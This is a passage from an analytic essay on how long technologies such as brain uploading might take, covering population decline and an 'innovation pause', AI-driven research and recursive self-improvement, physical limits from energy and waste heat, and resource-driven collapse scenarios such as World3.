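(His last fertility figure looks like a slip. On the arithmetic behind the other two, 1.68 children per woman would halve the population in about 93 years and leave 85 years' worth of innovation. A halving time of 120 years needs about 1.77.)

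With a halving time of 60 years, the first 60 years of decline would bring as much innovation as a growing economy produces in 28 years, and all the time after that would bring only another 15 years' worth. Hanson calls this near-halt an innovation pause, and thinks it would last until well after fertility rises again, plausibly many centuries later.

Hanson's projected pause in innovation gives a reason to expect a wait of centuries, which most of the long forecasts lack. If the neuroscientists whose median date for a human emulation was 2125 were imagining a century of progress at something like today's pace, even Hanson's slowest decline would allow slightly less progress than that. If uploading were not developed before the pause, it would have to wait until the pause ended. On his assumptions, uploading is therefore likely to arrive either within the next century or so or several centuries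 later.

Some of Hanson's simplifications make his estimate too high. A real economy would slow down before it began to shrink, and output would eventually fall faster than population, because a smaller economy loses the advantages of scale. He also expects fewer young people, who innovate more. But each extra year of growth before the peak adds a year to the total. If the economy kept growing for 60 years instead of 30, the middle row would give 103 years' worth. This exceeds Hanson's upper limit of 100 years, and it is compatible with a population that peaks late in this century.

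A reader of Overcoming Bias objected that Hanson has cause and effect mostly the wrong way round. The reader argued that innovation made population growth possible, and that much better institutions would produce more innovation than today even with a tenth of the population. Hanson replied that firms and governments have long tried to encourage innovation without much success. Still, more people could go into research. Suppose one worker in 100 did research and that share doubled every 60 years, while the population halved every 60 years. The number of researchers would stay constant for 360 years, when 64 workers in 100 would be researchers. That would prevent a pause for centuries, but a constant number of researchers would make slower and slower progress, as the example of chips shows.

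Fertility also differs between groups, and groups that have more children become a larger share of the population, which could eventually end the decline. If 1% of people belonged to communities that doubled every 30 years, while the rest of the population halved every 60 years, the total would fall to about 40% of its starting level by year 113, then recover fully by about year 195. This assumes that later generations in those communities keep having large families. The downward trends that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick found are a reason to doubt that, but their figures are for whole countries and could conceal small groups with much higher fertility.

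Another of Hanson's readers thought that a pause would not matter much, because if the population and the rate of innovation fell together, there would be fewer lifetimes per century but as much innovation per lifetime as before. This is a reasonable view of human welfare, but a pause still matters to someone whose brain is in storage, since the storage can fail in any year, however few people are alive.

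### Could AI replace the missing researchers?

Hanson's one large exception is human-level AI. If people build it cheaply enough before the decline goes too far, machines can replace the missing people and the economy can keep growing. He thought meeting that deadline would be quite a challenge, which fits his earlier estimate of two to four centuries.

The number of AI systems doing research doesn't depend on birth rates, and the supply of chips to run them is growing far faster than any human population. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the world's stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022. In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted that the effective workforce of each leading AI laboratory would grow within a year or two from a few thousand to tens of thousands,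 and then to hundreds of thousands, with AI systems making up nearly all of it.

The laboratories' own figures show rapid change. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes how its staff moved from writing all their own code, to copying short pieces from chatbots, to using agents that write and edit whole files. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports Anthropic's claims that its AI system Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5%, and that code output per person has risen eightfold. The median OpenAI researcher's use of coding agents cost almost nothing in February 2026 and roughly $600 a day by late August, according to a chart that Willison (2026) describes.

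Productivity surveys measure how much AI helps researchers more directly than code output or spending does, since researchers can write more code or use AI more without making more discoveries. Engineers at Anthropic estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, while technical workers in a wider survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. If such gains spread to all research, a factor of four would make up for two halvings of the population, or 120 years of decline in Hanson's middle case, and a factor of 1.4 would make up for about 29 years. After that, the decline would resume unless AI kept improving.

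Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, examine whether AI could keep improving through its own contribution to AI research. They look for a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up even though the number of human researchers and the supply of compute stay fixed. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

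- **The return to research**, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both were roughly tripling every year, so they set this at 1.
- **The response of capabilities to better algorithms.** They measure capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, and estimate this at about 6.5.
- **The response of research effort to more capable AI**, which nobody has measured properly.

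The missing quantity therefore has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. If the later fourfold gain is real, it amounts to about 9% per point. To reach the threshold, the engineers would have had to become roughly ten times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think that even the factor of four is very probably too high.

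So the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but it would still add to progress. 9% is three-fifths of 15%, and if that ratio stayed constant, a 10% improvement in algorithms would lead to a further 6%, then 3.6%, and so on, for a total of about 25%. AI would then delay an innovation pause and make it less severe, but progress would still depend on growth in something outside the loop.

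Cunningham and colleagues expect each extra point to have a growing effect. In April 2026, an Anthropic model made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models from the previous year. But research may run short of computing power for experiments, or of good data. AI might also become very good at improving algorithms, where a computer can quickly check the results, without becoming much better at anything else. That would do little for uploading, which requires finding out how synapses work in living animals.

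Two of the economists, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, work at METR, which measures what AI systems can do. In a note for METR (2026), they call the numerical estimate "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The estimate also leaves out the money that AI earns, which companies can spend on more chips. Replacing missing researchers is also easier than accelerating without outside help, because AI only has to make up for a population that shrinks by about 1% a year, and the supply of chips can keep growing.

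### Thorstad's objection to runaway progress

Some writers predict that AI will go beyond replacing missing researchers and improve itself until it is many times more intelligent than any human. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that they have not justified the growth rates this would need. Growth would have to stay rapid while intelligence increased by several orders of magnitude.

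Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where people catch the fish near the surface first and each later catch takes longer. He argues that replacing human researchers with AI would not change this, because the difficulty comes from the problem, not the researcher. Bottlenecks are another obstacle. If nine-tenths of a process became instantaneous and the rest could not speed up, the whole process would be only ten times as fast. For uploading, the slow part might be raising animals and waiting for them to learn something.

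Thorstad also thinks Chalmers gives too little evidence that progress would accelerate. Chalmers argued that a 10% increase in intelligence would probably lead to a larger increase in the next generation of machines, and pointed out that Alan Turing could design a computer while an average person could design nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, and that it gives no reason to think progress would keep accelerating through many generations of machines.

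Thorstad's argument that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear improvements in performance is less convincing. One of his examples is chess ratings, but the rating scale is logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Even with diminishing returns, the outcome depends on whether AI adds research effort faster than ideas become harder to find, and we can only find that out by measuring it. The return to research that Cunningham and colleagues use already accounts for diminishing returns, since it reflects the fact that inputs had to triple every year to keep algorithms improving at the same rate.

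Thorstad's best example comes from demography. A well-known 1960 model extrapolated the accelerating growth of the world's population and predicted that it would become infinite in 2026. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick think that in 2026 humanity is probably no longer replacing itself. The model's failure is also a reason to be cautious about Hanson's calculation, which extrapolates a decline that has not yet begun into an infinite future.

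Thorstad's objection doesn't rule out Hanson's exception. Thorstad is willing to grant, for the sake of argument, that AI may come close to human intelligence, and machines at that level could keep research going without an intelligence explosion. The pause is a more serious problem for people who think human-level AI is centuries away. They can't count on machines to replace the missing researchers, so they need another reason to believe that enough people will still be working on AI when the population is a fraction of its present size.

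## How long can growth continue before it meets physical limits?

Even if AI replaces the missing researchers, no innovation pause occurs, and the world economy keeps growing at about its present rate, growth would still run into limits on energy, heat and matter. On present trends, it would reach the first of these limits within a few centuries, long before Miller's million years.

### Energy use and sunlight

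*Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) gives the figures needed to compare human energy use with sunlight. People used about 180,000 terawatt-hours in 2022, an average of 20.5 terawatts (trillion watts). Sunlight reaches Earth at 1,360 watts per square metre, which averages out to 340 over the whole globe, including the night side. Earth reflects about 30% of this and absorbs the other 238 watts per square metre. Over a surface of 5.1 × 10<sup>14</sup> square metres, the total absorbed is about 121,000 terawatts, or 5,900 times what people use.

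At 2.3% a year, energy use grows tenfold in about a century. It would equal all the sunlight that Earth absorbs after:

ln(5,900) / ln(1.023) ≈ 380 years

Errors in most of these inputs barely change the estimate. Counting reflected sunlight adds 16 years, and doubling the starting figure subtracts 30. The growth rate has a larger effect. Balbi and Lingam put energy use in 1800 at about 6,000 terawatt-hours, so it grew 30-fold by 2022, an average of 1.5% a year. At that rate, growth would reach the limit in a little under 600 years.

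The physicist Tom Murphy made a well-known version of this calculation, starting from 18 terawatts and assuming tenfold growth each century. According to UC San Diego, his university, he finds that energy use would exceed all the sunlight striking Earth in 400 years and the entire output of the Sun in 1,300. Murphy doesn't expect this to happen. His point is that the historical trend can't last. In an update on the *Personal Energy Cubes* page of his blog, he supports this by acknowledging an "obvious departure from exponential growth" in American energy use in recent decades.

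### Waste heat

A planet could become too hot before it ran short of energy. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and heat from fossil fuels or nuclear reactors adds to what the Sun supplies. Earth has to warm until it radiates the extra heat into space. Because radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, Balbi and Lingam's equation for the warming, with Earth's values filled in, is:

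warming in °C = 288 × [(1 + *Q*/238)<sup>1/4</sup> − 1]

*Q* is the waste heat in watts per square metre, and 288 is Earth's average surface temperature in kelvin. Today *Q* is 0.04, compared with 2.7 for the warming effect of the greenhouse gases people have added. Balbi and Lingam use two danger points: warming of about 6 °C, which might be enough to cause a global collapse of biodiversity, and about 42 °C, which could start the loss of the planet's water. The table applies their equation, starting from today.

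| Growth in energy use | 6 °C of warming | 42 °C of warming | Use equals absorbed sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 630 years | 840 years | 870 years |
| 2% a year | 310 years | 420 years | 440 years |
| 2.3% a year | 270 years | 370 years | 380 years |

Balbi and Lingam estimate that a planet whose energy use grows by around 1% a year would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years. They count from the start of exponential growth, which for Earth was about 1800. Their model is crude, but for the waste heat expected over the United States and western Europe in 2100, it gave 0.36 °C of warming, compared with 0.44 to 0.54 °C in detailed climate simulations. Because it gave less warming than the simulations, the model, if anything, overestimates how long a planet would stay habitable.

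Better technology would not delay the heating for long. If engineers cut the waste heat from each unit of energy by 90%, growth of 2.3% would cancel the gain in a century. Solar panels add less heat than reactors because they mostly collect sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway. At best, they cause 30% of the heating that a reactor would, which delays the problem by another 53 years. Panels on Earth also can't collect more sunlight than falls on the planet.

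Balbi and Lingam think a technological species could go extinct, stop increasing its energy use, or move its industry into space. It might also shade its planet from some of the sunlight. Moving into space would allow far greater energy use, but if that use grew 2.3% a year, people would need the Sun's entire output in about 1,340 years.

### More value than atoms

In *Limits to growth*, the economist Hanson (2009) applies the argument to the size of the economy. If the world economy doubled every 15 years, it would grow by a factor of 10<sup>200</sup> over ten thousand years. Vinding's *The future of growth* quotes Hanson's point that our galaxy has only about 10<sup>70</sup> atoms, so each atom would have to support an economy equivalent to 10<sup>140</sup> people at today's standard of living.

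In *This Can't Go On*, the writer Holden Karnofsky calculates that growth of 2% a year would make the economy 3 × 10<sup>70</sup> times its present size after 8,200 years. He estimates that the galaxy probably has fewer than 10<sup>70</sup> atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time. He concludes that growth can't continue at today's pace for that long, since each atom would have to sustain several economies the size of today's world economy.

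The economist Bryan Caplan was "baffled" by Hanson's argument. "Economics is about value, not matter", he wrote on Econlib (2009). He thought that, if people accept vivid virtual goods as substitutes for real ones, there was no reason why growth of 1% or even 10% couldn't continue forever inside simulations, with everyone presiding over a private utopia. In a follow-up, *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky reports a similar objection from some readers, who thought "ever-increasing creativity" could keep improving life without using more material.

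The objection is serious because no physical law limits how valuable an atom can be. A reader discussing *This Can't Go On* on the Effective Altruism Forum found the connection between atoms and economic output "a bit obscure". Value can also depend on how people arrange things, and a row of 240 switches has more possible settings than the galaxy has atoms. But for growth to continue, new arrangements would have to keep becoming more valuable to people at a compounding rate. If creativity made every atom a billion times more valuable, 2% annual growth would use up that gain in about 1,050 years.

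The argument from atoms is therefore weaker than the one from heat, which doesn't depend on what anyone values. But Caplan's objection does little to support technology forecasts. Although a song can become more valuable without using more energy, physical computers would have to perform the 10<sup>76</sup> FLOP that one such forecast needed in the 2390s.

### Kardashev's dates

Some very long dates come from assuming that energy use will keep growing anyway. In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed a scale for civilisations that people might detect across space. A Type II civilisation uses as much power as its star produces, and a Type III uses as much as its galaxy. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024) quotes his calculation that, with growth of 1% a year, human energy use would equal the Sun's output in 3,200 years and that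 of 100 billion similar stars in 5,800. Kardashev saw "no reasons" to expect substantially slower growth.

Kardashev's arithmetic is right. He started from about 4 terawatts, and at 1% a year, energy use would take about 3,240 years to reach the Sun's output, which is 10<sup>14</sup> times as large. But the date depends almost entirely on the growth rate. The same increase takes 1,420 years at 2.3%, and fewer than 500 at 7%, the rate the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner assumed in 1975. Energy use grew by nearly 3% a year from Kardashev's starting figure to 2022, so his rate was much too low for the first six decades of a forecast covering thousands of years.

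The date for the galaxy is even less realistic because the exponential curve leaves out travel time. Light takes tens of thousands of years to cross the Milky Way, so nobody could collect its energy within 5,800 years. Balbi and Lingam cite estimates of 10 million to a billion years for settling the whole galaxy.

In *Projections of Earth's technosphere: Luminosity and mass as limits to growth*, Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis (2024) treat Kardashev's scale as an upper limit on the starlight a civilisation could collect within a certain volume. They stress that it does not predict how much any civilisation will collect. They also speculate about civilisations that consume the mass of stars directly. Even if people could turn the Sun's entire mass into energy, it would last only about 2,500 years at 2.3% growth.

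### A thousand years with and without growth

Haqq-Misra and colleagues wanted an alternative to extrapolating a single trend. They listed possible political, economic, social and technological conditions a thousand years from now, which gave 5,760 combinations. They removed combinations that contradicted themselves, grouped similar ones, and developed the remaining ten into detailed scenarios. Anthropic's Claude drafted descriptions, but the researchers judged consistency.

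| Outcome after 1,000 years | Scenarios | Energy use compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| Stable, no growth | 5 | from a twentieth to 5 times |
| Repeated growth and collapse | 1 | about 3 times, before the next collapse |
| Slow growth, 0.12% to 0.35% a year | 3 | 3 to 33 times |
| Growth of 0.98% a year | 1 | about 17,000 times |

Only the last scenario comes close to Kardashev's 1%. In it, conscious AI systems leave Earth and build across the solar system, while the people who stay behind live without scarcity. In two of the five stable futures, people have lost much of today's advanced technology. In another, they have made Mars habitable and are experimenting with merging biology and machines, although their energy use has leveled off at about five times today's.

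As Haqq-Misra and colleagues acknowledge, these scenarios don't show how likely any such future is, and they left out human extinction from the start. They calculated energy use by giving every person 75 gigajoules a year, close to today's world average, so the scenarios assume that advanced technology needs no more energy per person. Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis suggest this could happen because general AI might raise efficiency fast enough for technology to advance without an exponentially growing energy supply.

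Even this method covers far less time than Miller's larger figure. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2025), a later study of the same ten scenarios, leaves versions set 10,000 and 100,000 years from now for future work.

### Invention after growth ends

Invention can continue after growth stops, because a society with constant output can still pay researchers every year. Some technologies may also arrive long before then. Physical limits on growth have almost no bearing on the surveyed neuroscientists' median date of 2125 for a human brain emulation. Even if energy use rose tenfold by that year, it would still be less than 0.2% of the sunlight Earth absorbs, and its waste heat would warm the planet by only about 0.1 °C.

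A technology that is still missing when growth ends could take much longer. Hanson's assumption about a shrinking economy, that innovation is proportional to total output, also works for one that stays the same size. If the economy would otherwise have doubled every *D* years, then *t* years without growth bring as much innovation as *T* years with it:

*T* = *D* × log<sub>2</sub>(1 + *t* × ln 2 / *D*)

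The table uses the recent doubling time of 23.9 years and supposes that growth stops today.

| Years without growth | Equivalent years of growth |
|---|---|
| 100 | 47 |
| 1,000 | 117 |
| 10,000 | 196 |
| 1,000,000 | 354 |

Under these assumptions, a technology that would take 354 years to develop with continued growth would take a million years if the economy never grew again. A figure like Miller's could be interpreted this way, though he did not derive it like this. If growth instead lasted another 200 years before output levelled off, the wait would be only about 3,200 years, because the later economy would be some 330 times larger and could do far more research each year. We can't choose between these dates because nobody knows when growth will end.

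Growth might also speed up before it ends. According to the Progress Forum's summary of *This Can't Go On*, one of Karnofsky's alternatives to steady growth is an "explosion", perhaps caused by a new general-purpose technology. The economy would then reach its limits sooner, but it might produce many of the missing inventions first.

Exponential growth can still be a reasonable assumption when the goal is limited. The estimate that mapping a human brain would take 94 years, if mapping speed doubled every decade, requires mapping to become about 700 times faster. No known physical limit rules that out. Kardashev's date for when humanity would use as much energy as the Sun puts out requires energy use to grow 100-trillion-fold. At his rate of 1% a year, people who stayed on Earth would face dangerous waste heat more than two thousand years before that date.

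## Could shortages or collapse end industrial progress first?

Waste heat would not stop growth for centuries, but industry might run short of fuel or minerals much sooner. In *Of Men and Galaxies*, the astronomer Fred Hoyle (1964) argued that once the coal, oil and rich metal ores were gone, no species "however competent" could climb from primitive conditions to advanced technology. Another intelligent species therefore could not take over if humans failed. He called the climb "a one-shot affair" and thought this was true of every inhabited planet.

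Hoyle's worry can support three claims about a technology that is centuries away. The strongest is that industrial progress will end before the technology arrives. A weaker claim is that progress may end first, which limits how confident anyone can be that the technology will ever arrive. The third claim doesn't require a collapse. If two centuries of rapid progress depended on fuels that people can burn only once, they are a poor guide to how fast later progress will be.

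### Greer's long decline

The American writer John Michael Greer argues in Resilience's *The long road down* that civilisations end by gradual disintegration, which usually takes 150 to 350 years. On his blog, Ecosophia, he expects a "deindustrial dark age" a couple of centuries from now. He rejects the objection that modern civilisation is too large and too technological to follow the old pattern, because small river-valley societies and literate empires with international trade have all declined in the same way and over the same length of time.

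Greer's *The Next Ten Billion Years* (Resilience, 2013) is part forecast and part fable. In it, the world's population peaks at 8.5 billion around 2023 and falls to 3 billion by about 2113, after fossil fuel production has stopped and most alternatives have proved unaffordable. In a thousand years, 100 million people are emerging from a dark age. In a million years, the 664th global civilisation is building floating cities. None of these civilisations achieves AI, and a much later species proves that it was never practical.

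The decline Greer describes is slow enough to leave time for more invention. If the population falls from 8.5 billion to 3 billion in 90 years, it halves every 60 years. That is also the rate in the middle case of Hanson's innovation pause, where the whole decline brings as much innovation as 43 more years of growth. Greer's scenario would produce less, because the economy would shrink faster than the population. But if human-level AI is only a few years away, as some people expect, it requires very little of that innovation.

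The later civilisations are a problem for Greer's argument if AI is possible at all. If each had even a 1% chance of building human-level AI, the chance that all 664 would fail would be about 0.1%. His argument therefore works only if AI is practically impossible, and a fuel shortage wouldn't show that. Separately from his argument about decline, Greer doubts the technology itself. In Ecosophia's *The End of the Bureaucratic Era*, he writes that large language models produce statistically likely sequences of words, pixels or code and are "not intelligent in any meaningful sense".

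### How World3 produces a collapse

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) is the best-known attempt to calculate how industrial growth might end. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote it for the Club of Rome and built a computer model called World3, which simulates population, industrial capital (factories, machines and other equipment), agriculture, non-renewable resources and pollution from 1900 to 2100.

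Two feedback loops drive growth in the model. A larger population has more children, and more capital produces more output to invest in further capital. Other connections hold growth back. For example, as people use up the best mines, they need more capital to obtain each tonne of material, which leaves less capital to produce everything else.

A simplified example shows how this can turn growth into decline. Suppose capital worth 100 produces output worth 33 a year. People reinvest a quarter of the output, and equipment worth 5 wears out each year. If 5% of the capital is used to obtain resources, the rest produces about 31. People reinvest almost 8 of that, so capital grows by almost 3. If obtaining resources takes 40% of the capital, reinvestment only replaces what wears out, and capital stops growing. At 60%, capital shrinks by almost 2 a year, even though the mines are still working.

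In its "standard run", the team assumed no great change in human values or in how the world economy worked. About 95% of the original resources remained in 1970, but continued growth then depleted them quickly. Investment could no longer keep up with wear, and industry collapsed. Farms and hospitals followed because they depended on industrial products such as fertiliser. Population kept rising for a while, then fell as people ran short of food and health care.

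The team had assumed a 250-year supply of resources at the 1970 rate of use, which they considered optimistic. Growth in use makes the supply run out much sooner. If use grows by a fraction *g* each year, a supply that would last *S* years at a constant rate lasts about ln(1 + *gS*) / *g* years.

| Growth in use | 250-year supply lasts | 500-year supply lasts | 2,500-year supply lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
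| None | 250 years | 500 years | 2,500 years |
| 1% a year | 125 years | 179 years | 326 years |
| 2% a year | 90 years | 120 years | 197 years |
| 4% a year | 60 years | 76 years | 115 years |

At 4% growth, doubling the supply adds only 16 years. When the team doubled the resources in World3, growth likewise continued a little longer before pollution stopped it. They then added other improvements, most of them starting in 1975.

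| What the team assumed | What ended growth |
|---|---|
| Standard run | Resource depletion |
| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| Twice the resources, plus recycling that cuts the need for new material to a quarter | Pollution |
| The same, plus pollution per unit of output cut to a quarter | Food shortage |
| The same, plus doubled crop yields | Pollution, as industry grows fourfold |
| Recycling and pollution control, plus perfect birth control but no extra crop yields | Food shortage, about 20 years later |
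| All of these together | Depletion, pollution and food shortage at once, before 2100 |

The team wrote that none of these runs was a prediction, and left the vertical scales off their graphs so that readers would not take the numbers too seriously. But they also wrote that, without a major change in the system, growth in population and industry would "certainly stop within the next century, at the latest". *Beyond the Limits* (1992), by Meadows, Meadows and Randers, restated the original conclusion as a conditional forecast, in which a "sudden and uncontrollable decline" was the most probable result if growth trends continued unchanged.

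Invention could continue after growth ends. The Club of Rome report included model runs in which people deliberately kept population and capital constant, and the team thought basic scientific research could flourish in such a world. They pointed out that the discoverers of atomic energy were not worried about running out of fossil fuel, and that the first genetic experiments took place in a monastery. A planned halt to growth would therefore undermine a long-range technology forecast much less than a collapse, which would also shut down laboratories.

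### Fifty years of data

Critics often dismiss *The Limits to Growth* for predictions it didn't make. Bostrom mistakenly writes that it predicted economic collapse and mass starvation by the 1980s or 1990s. In *Update to limits to growth* (2021), Gaya Herrington notes that the downturns in the book's graphs all come after 2000. She traces a similar claim, that resources would run out by 1990, to a 1972 review.

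Herrington, then at the consultancy KPMG, compared four scenarios from the 2004 version of World3 with real data on ten variables, such as population, food per person and industrial output per person. She counted how often each scenario came closest to the data, provided it was also reasonably accurate. When scenarios tied, she counted all of them.

| Scenario | Outcome in World3 | Variables it fitted best |
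|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Collapse from resource depletion | 4 |
| Business as usual with twice the resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 |
| Exceptionally fast technological progress | Decline from the rising cost of technology, but no collapse | 7 |
| The same progress, plus a deliberate limit on industrial growth | Population and welfare stabilise | 3 |
| None | | 2 |

In the two scenarios that fitted best, growth stops within about a decade of her study, but collapse follows in only one. She could not say which the world was following, because the two hardly differ before 2020 and all her data came from before they diverge. The close fit is therefore weak evidence of a coming collapse.

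The model matched recent changes less well than levels. Herrington calculated the error as the model's change over five years minus the real change, divided by the real change. An error below −100% means that the two changes were in opposite directions. For food per person, the four scenarios' errors ranged from −193% to −342%, so the model's change was in the wrong direction in all of them. Herrington warns that a small real change inflates these percentages, but it can't make two changes in the same direction look opposite.

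In *Recalibration of limits to growth*, Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023) selected 35 of the model's fixed numbers, such as the average lifetime of industrial equipment, and had a computer vary them one at a time to find values that better matched the past 50 years. This reduced the overall error by 18% compared with business as usual. The adjusted model still showed a collapse between 2024 and 2030, caused by resource depletion.

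There are good reasons not to rely on that date. The adjustments raised the fraction of people who take part in the labour force from 0.75 to 1.02. A fraction of people can't exceed 1, so the computer was improving the fit by making the model less realistic. The fit for human welfare became twice as bad as in business as usual, and the fits for food and resources became slightly worse. When the researchers started the search with twice the resources, they ended up with a larger stock of resources and a slightly better overall fit, so fifty years of data evidently can't determine how much is left.

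Nebel and colleagues acknowledge that the data are poorest for resources and pollution, the two possible causes of collapse, and that the timing of the peak "cannot be relied upon". They used fossil fuel consumption to represent all non-renewable resources and carbon dioxide to represent all pollution. They also took recent falls in measures of education and welfare as signs of a turning point, but these came around the time of the Covid-19 pandemic, which their model, World3, can't reproduce. They don't trust the model's path after the peak either, because people would reorganise their societies during a collapse, while World3 keeps the old relationships fixed. That path matters most for a forecast of AI or uploading, since it would show whether industry recovers.

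### Prices, substitutes and solar power

Economists objected to World3 from the start. As Herrington recounts, Robert Solow argued that scarcity raises prices, which gives people a reason to use less, recycle more and look for substitutes. He similarly expected growing pollution to lead to stricter rules and higher taxes. Others thought the team had underestimated people's ability to invent solutions.

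The team replied that several of their runs already included more invention than history would suggest, and growth still ended. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks one large improvement would be enough. But most of the improvements in the 1972 runs were one-time changes, and compounding growth eventually overtakes any one-time improvement. In the fast-technology scenario that Herrington tested, technology improves by 4% every year, and the collapse becomes a milder decline. The result depends heavily on how long invention continues, which is what the two sides disagree about.

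Copper illustrates the economists' argument. According to the US Geological Survey, known reserves were about 280 million tonnes in 1970. Miners have since extracted more than twice that amount, yet reserves are now close to a billion tonnes, because higher prices and better methods made poorer ores worth mining. Reserves can't keep growing forever, and new mines take years to open. The International Energy Agency warned in its 2025 outlook for critical minerals that existing and planned copper mines would fall about 30% short of demand by 2035. Such a shortage would raise prices and delay projects, but it would not mean the metal had run out.

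Energy substitution has also gone further than the team could have known in 1972. The International Renewable Energy Agency found that the average cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by 90% between 2010 and 2023. BloombergNEF reports a similar fall in the price of lithium-ion battery packs since 2010. Greer's forecast that most alternatives would prove unaffordable without cheap fossil fuel looks weaker than it did in 2013. Factories still use a lot of coal power to make solar panels, but a modern panel typically generates the energy used to make it within about a year or two and lasts for decades, so solar power could in principle supply the energy to make replacement panels.

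These falling costs also complicate the tests of World3. Both Herrington and Nebel's group used fossil fuels to represent non-renewable resources, but leaving coal in the ground because solar power is cheaper is not a shortage. Cheap solar power is also the best answer to the claim about pace. Fossil fuels did power much of the progress of the past two centuries, but Earth absorbs thousands of times as much energy from sunlight as people use, so the end of those fuels need not mean less energy. Steelmaking, fertiliser production, shipping and aviation are harder to run on electricity, though, and a difficult transition could still slow research for decades.

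Prices do less to control pollution because nobody owns the atmosphere. Herrington cites an estimate that fossil fuel subsidies, including damage that users don't pay for, came to 6.4% of the world's economic output. Bostrom nevertheless expects other influences on growth to outweigh the economic harm from climate change. He cites the Stern Review, a British government report that estimated unchecked warming would do as much harm as a permanent cut of 5 to 20% in consumption per person. At 2% annual growth, an economy makes up a 20% loss in about 11 years. But that recovery depends on continued growth, which pollution can stop in World3 by reducing food production and raising the death rate.

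### Could survivors rebuild?

Hoyle's argument implies that industry would never return after a collapse. Bostrom doubts that humanity could survive a collapse and never rebuild, but he doesn't discuss fuel in that argument, and a lack of fuel is the most obvious reason he could be wrong.

Metals can be reused, unlike fuels, though Hoyle treated the two alike. Most of the iron and copper that miners have extracted is still in buildings, cables and rubbish dumps, often in a purer form than any ore. Survivors of a collapse could collect it with simple tools, at least until it corroded or became too scattered. Unlike the first industrial societies, they would already know that engines, vaccines and electric generators are possible, and they might have books explaining how to make them.

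Heat is harder to replace. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote *The Knowledge* (2014), a guide to restarting civilisation, argued in his 2015 Aeon essay *Out of the Ashes* that an industrial revolution without coal would be very difficult, but perhaps not impossible. Charcoal can replace coal in smelting iron, as it still does in parts of Brazil's industry. Gas from heated wood powered many vehicles during the Second World War. Survivors who understood generators could also generate electricity from water and wind without first going through an age of steam.

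How much wood they would need depends mostly on how many of them there were. Suppose a hectare of managed woodland yields five tonnes of dry wood a year, which contains about 90 gigajoules of energy. At today's world average of about 75 gigajoules per person, each person would need about 0.8 hectares. Eight billion people would need 6.7 billion hectares, but the world has only about 4 billion hectares of forest. Greer's 100 million people would need about 83 million hectares, or 2% of that forest. Making charcoal wastes more than half of the wood's energy, so uses that require charcoal would take several times as much land, but they would still have plenty of forest.

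A small society could therefore keep some industry going without fossil fuels, but it would have few researchers. If 100 million people devoted the same share of their workforce to research as the world does now, they would need about 80 years to match one year of the world's current research, and 8,000 years to match a century of it. This weaker version of Hoyle's argument allows for recovery but still gives a reason to expect a wait of thousands of years. The wait would be shorter if the population grew again, or if working AI systems survived the collapse.

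The philosopher William MacAskill is more hopeful. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he argues that survivors of a catastrophe that killed most people would probably recover, because they would still have knowledge, crops and useful materials. He worries that people may burn the coal that is easiest to reach, which is one of his reasons for leaving it in the ground. Much of that coal remains, so Hoyle's description of a planet without any does not yet fit Earth. That could change if people dig up the shallow deposits before solar power replaces coal.

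Many societies have fallen, but none of those cases tests Hoyle's claim. Samuel Arbesman's *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011) found that 41 ancient empires lasted about 220 years on average, and that their risk of ending did not seem to depend on their age. Marten Scheffer and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, studied more than 300 premodern states and found that the risk rose over roughly the first two centuries and then levelled off. If a state has a constant risk of ending and lasts 220 years on average, it has about a 1% chance of lasting a thousand, so one government is unlikely to fund a project for that long. But when a state ends, its technology seldom disappears, because neighbours and successors usually keep what is useful.

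Bostrom summarises two broader explanations of why societies collapse. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter argued that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, with more officials, infrastructure and soldiers, until each addition takes more resources than it returns. Jared Diamond gave more weight to environmental damage, and warned that people may accept a slow decline because each step is too small to notice. Tainter's account resembles the fall in research productivity that economists have measured. But a society still makes some progress when it gets less from each researcher, whereas one that can't sustain its complexity may lose what it has.

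### What centuries of delay would do to the dates

A single interruption matters much more to a short timeline than to a long one. Suppose a collapse stops all research for 500 years, and research then resumes where it left off. A technology that needed another 1,000 years of work would take 1,500 years, but one that needed a million years would take 1,000,500, a difference too small to matter to a forecast like Miller's.

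But civilisation could collapse many times in a million years. The table compares a single interruption with a repeating cycle of 500 productive years followed by 500 lost years.

| | Technology needs 1,000 years of work | Technology needs a million years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait with a single interruption | 1,500 years | 1,000,500 years |
| Wait with repeated interruptions | 1,500 years | about 2 million years |
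| Chance of finishing if each repeated interruption has a 1% chance of being permanent | 99% | about 2 in a billion |

The longer project has to survive 1,999 collapses, compared with one for the shorter project. Even near-certain recovery from each collapse does little to support a million-year forecast, unless civilisation eventually becomes much safer.

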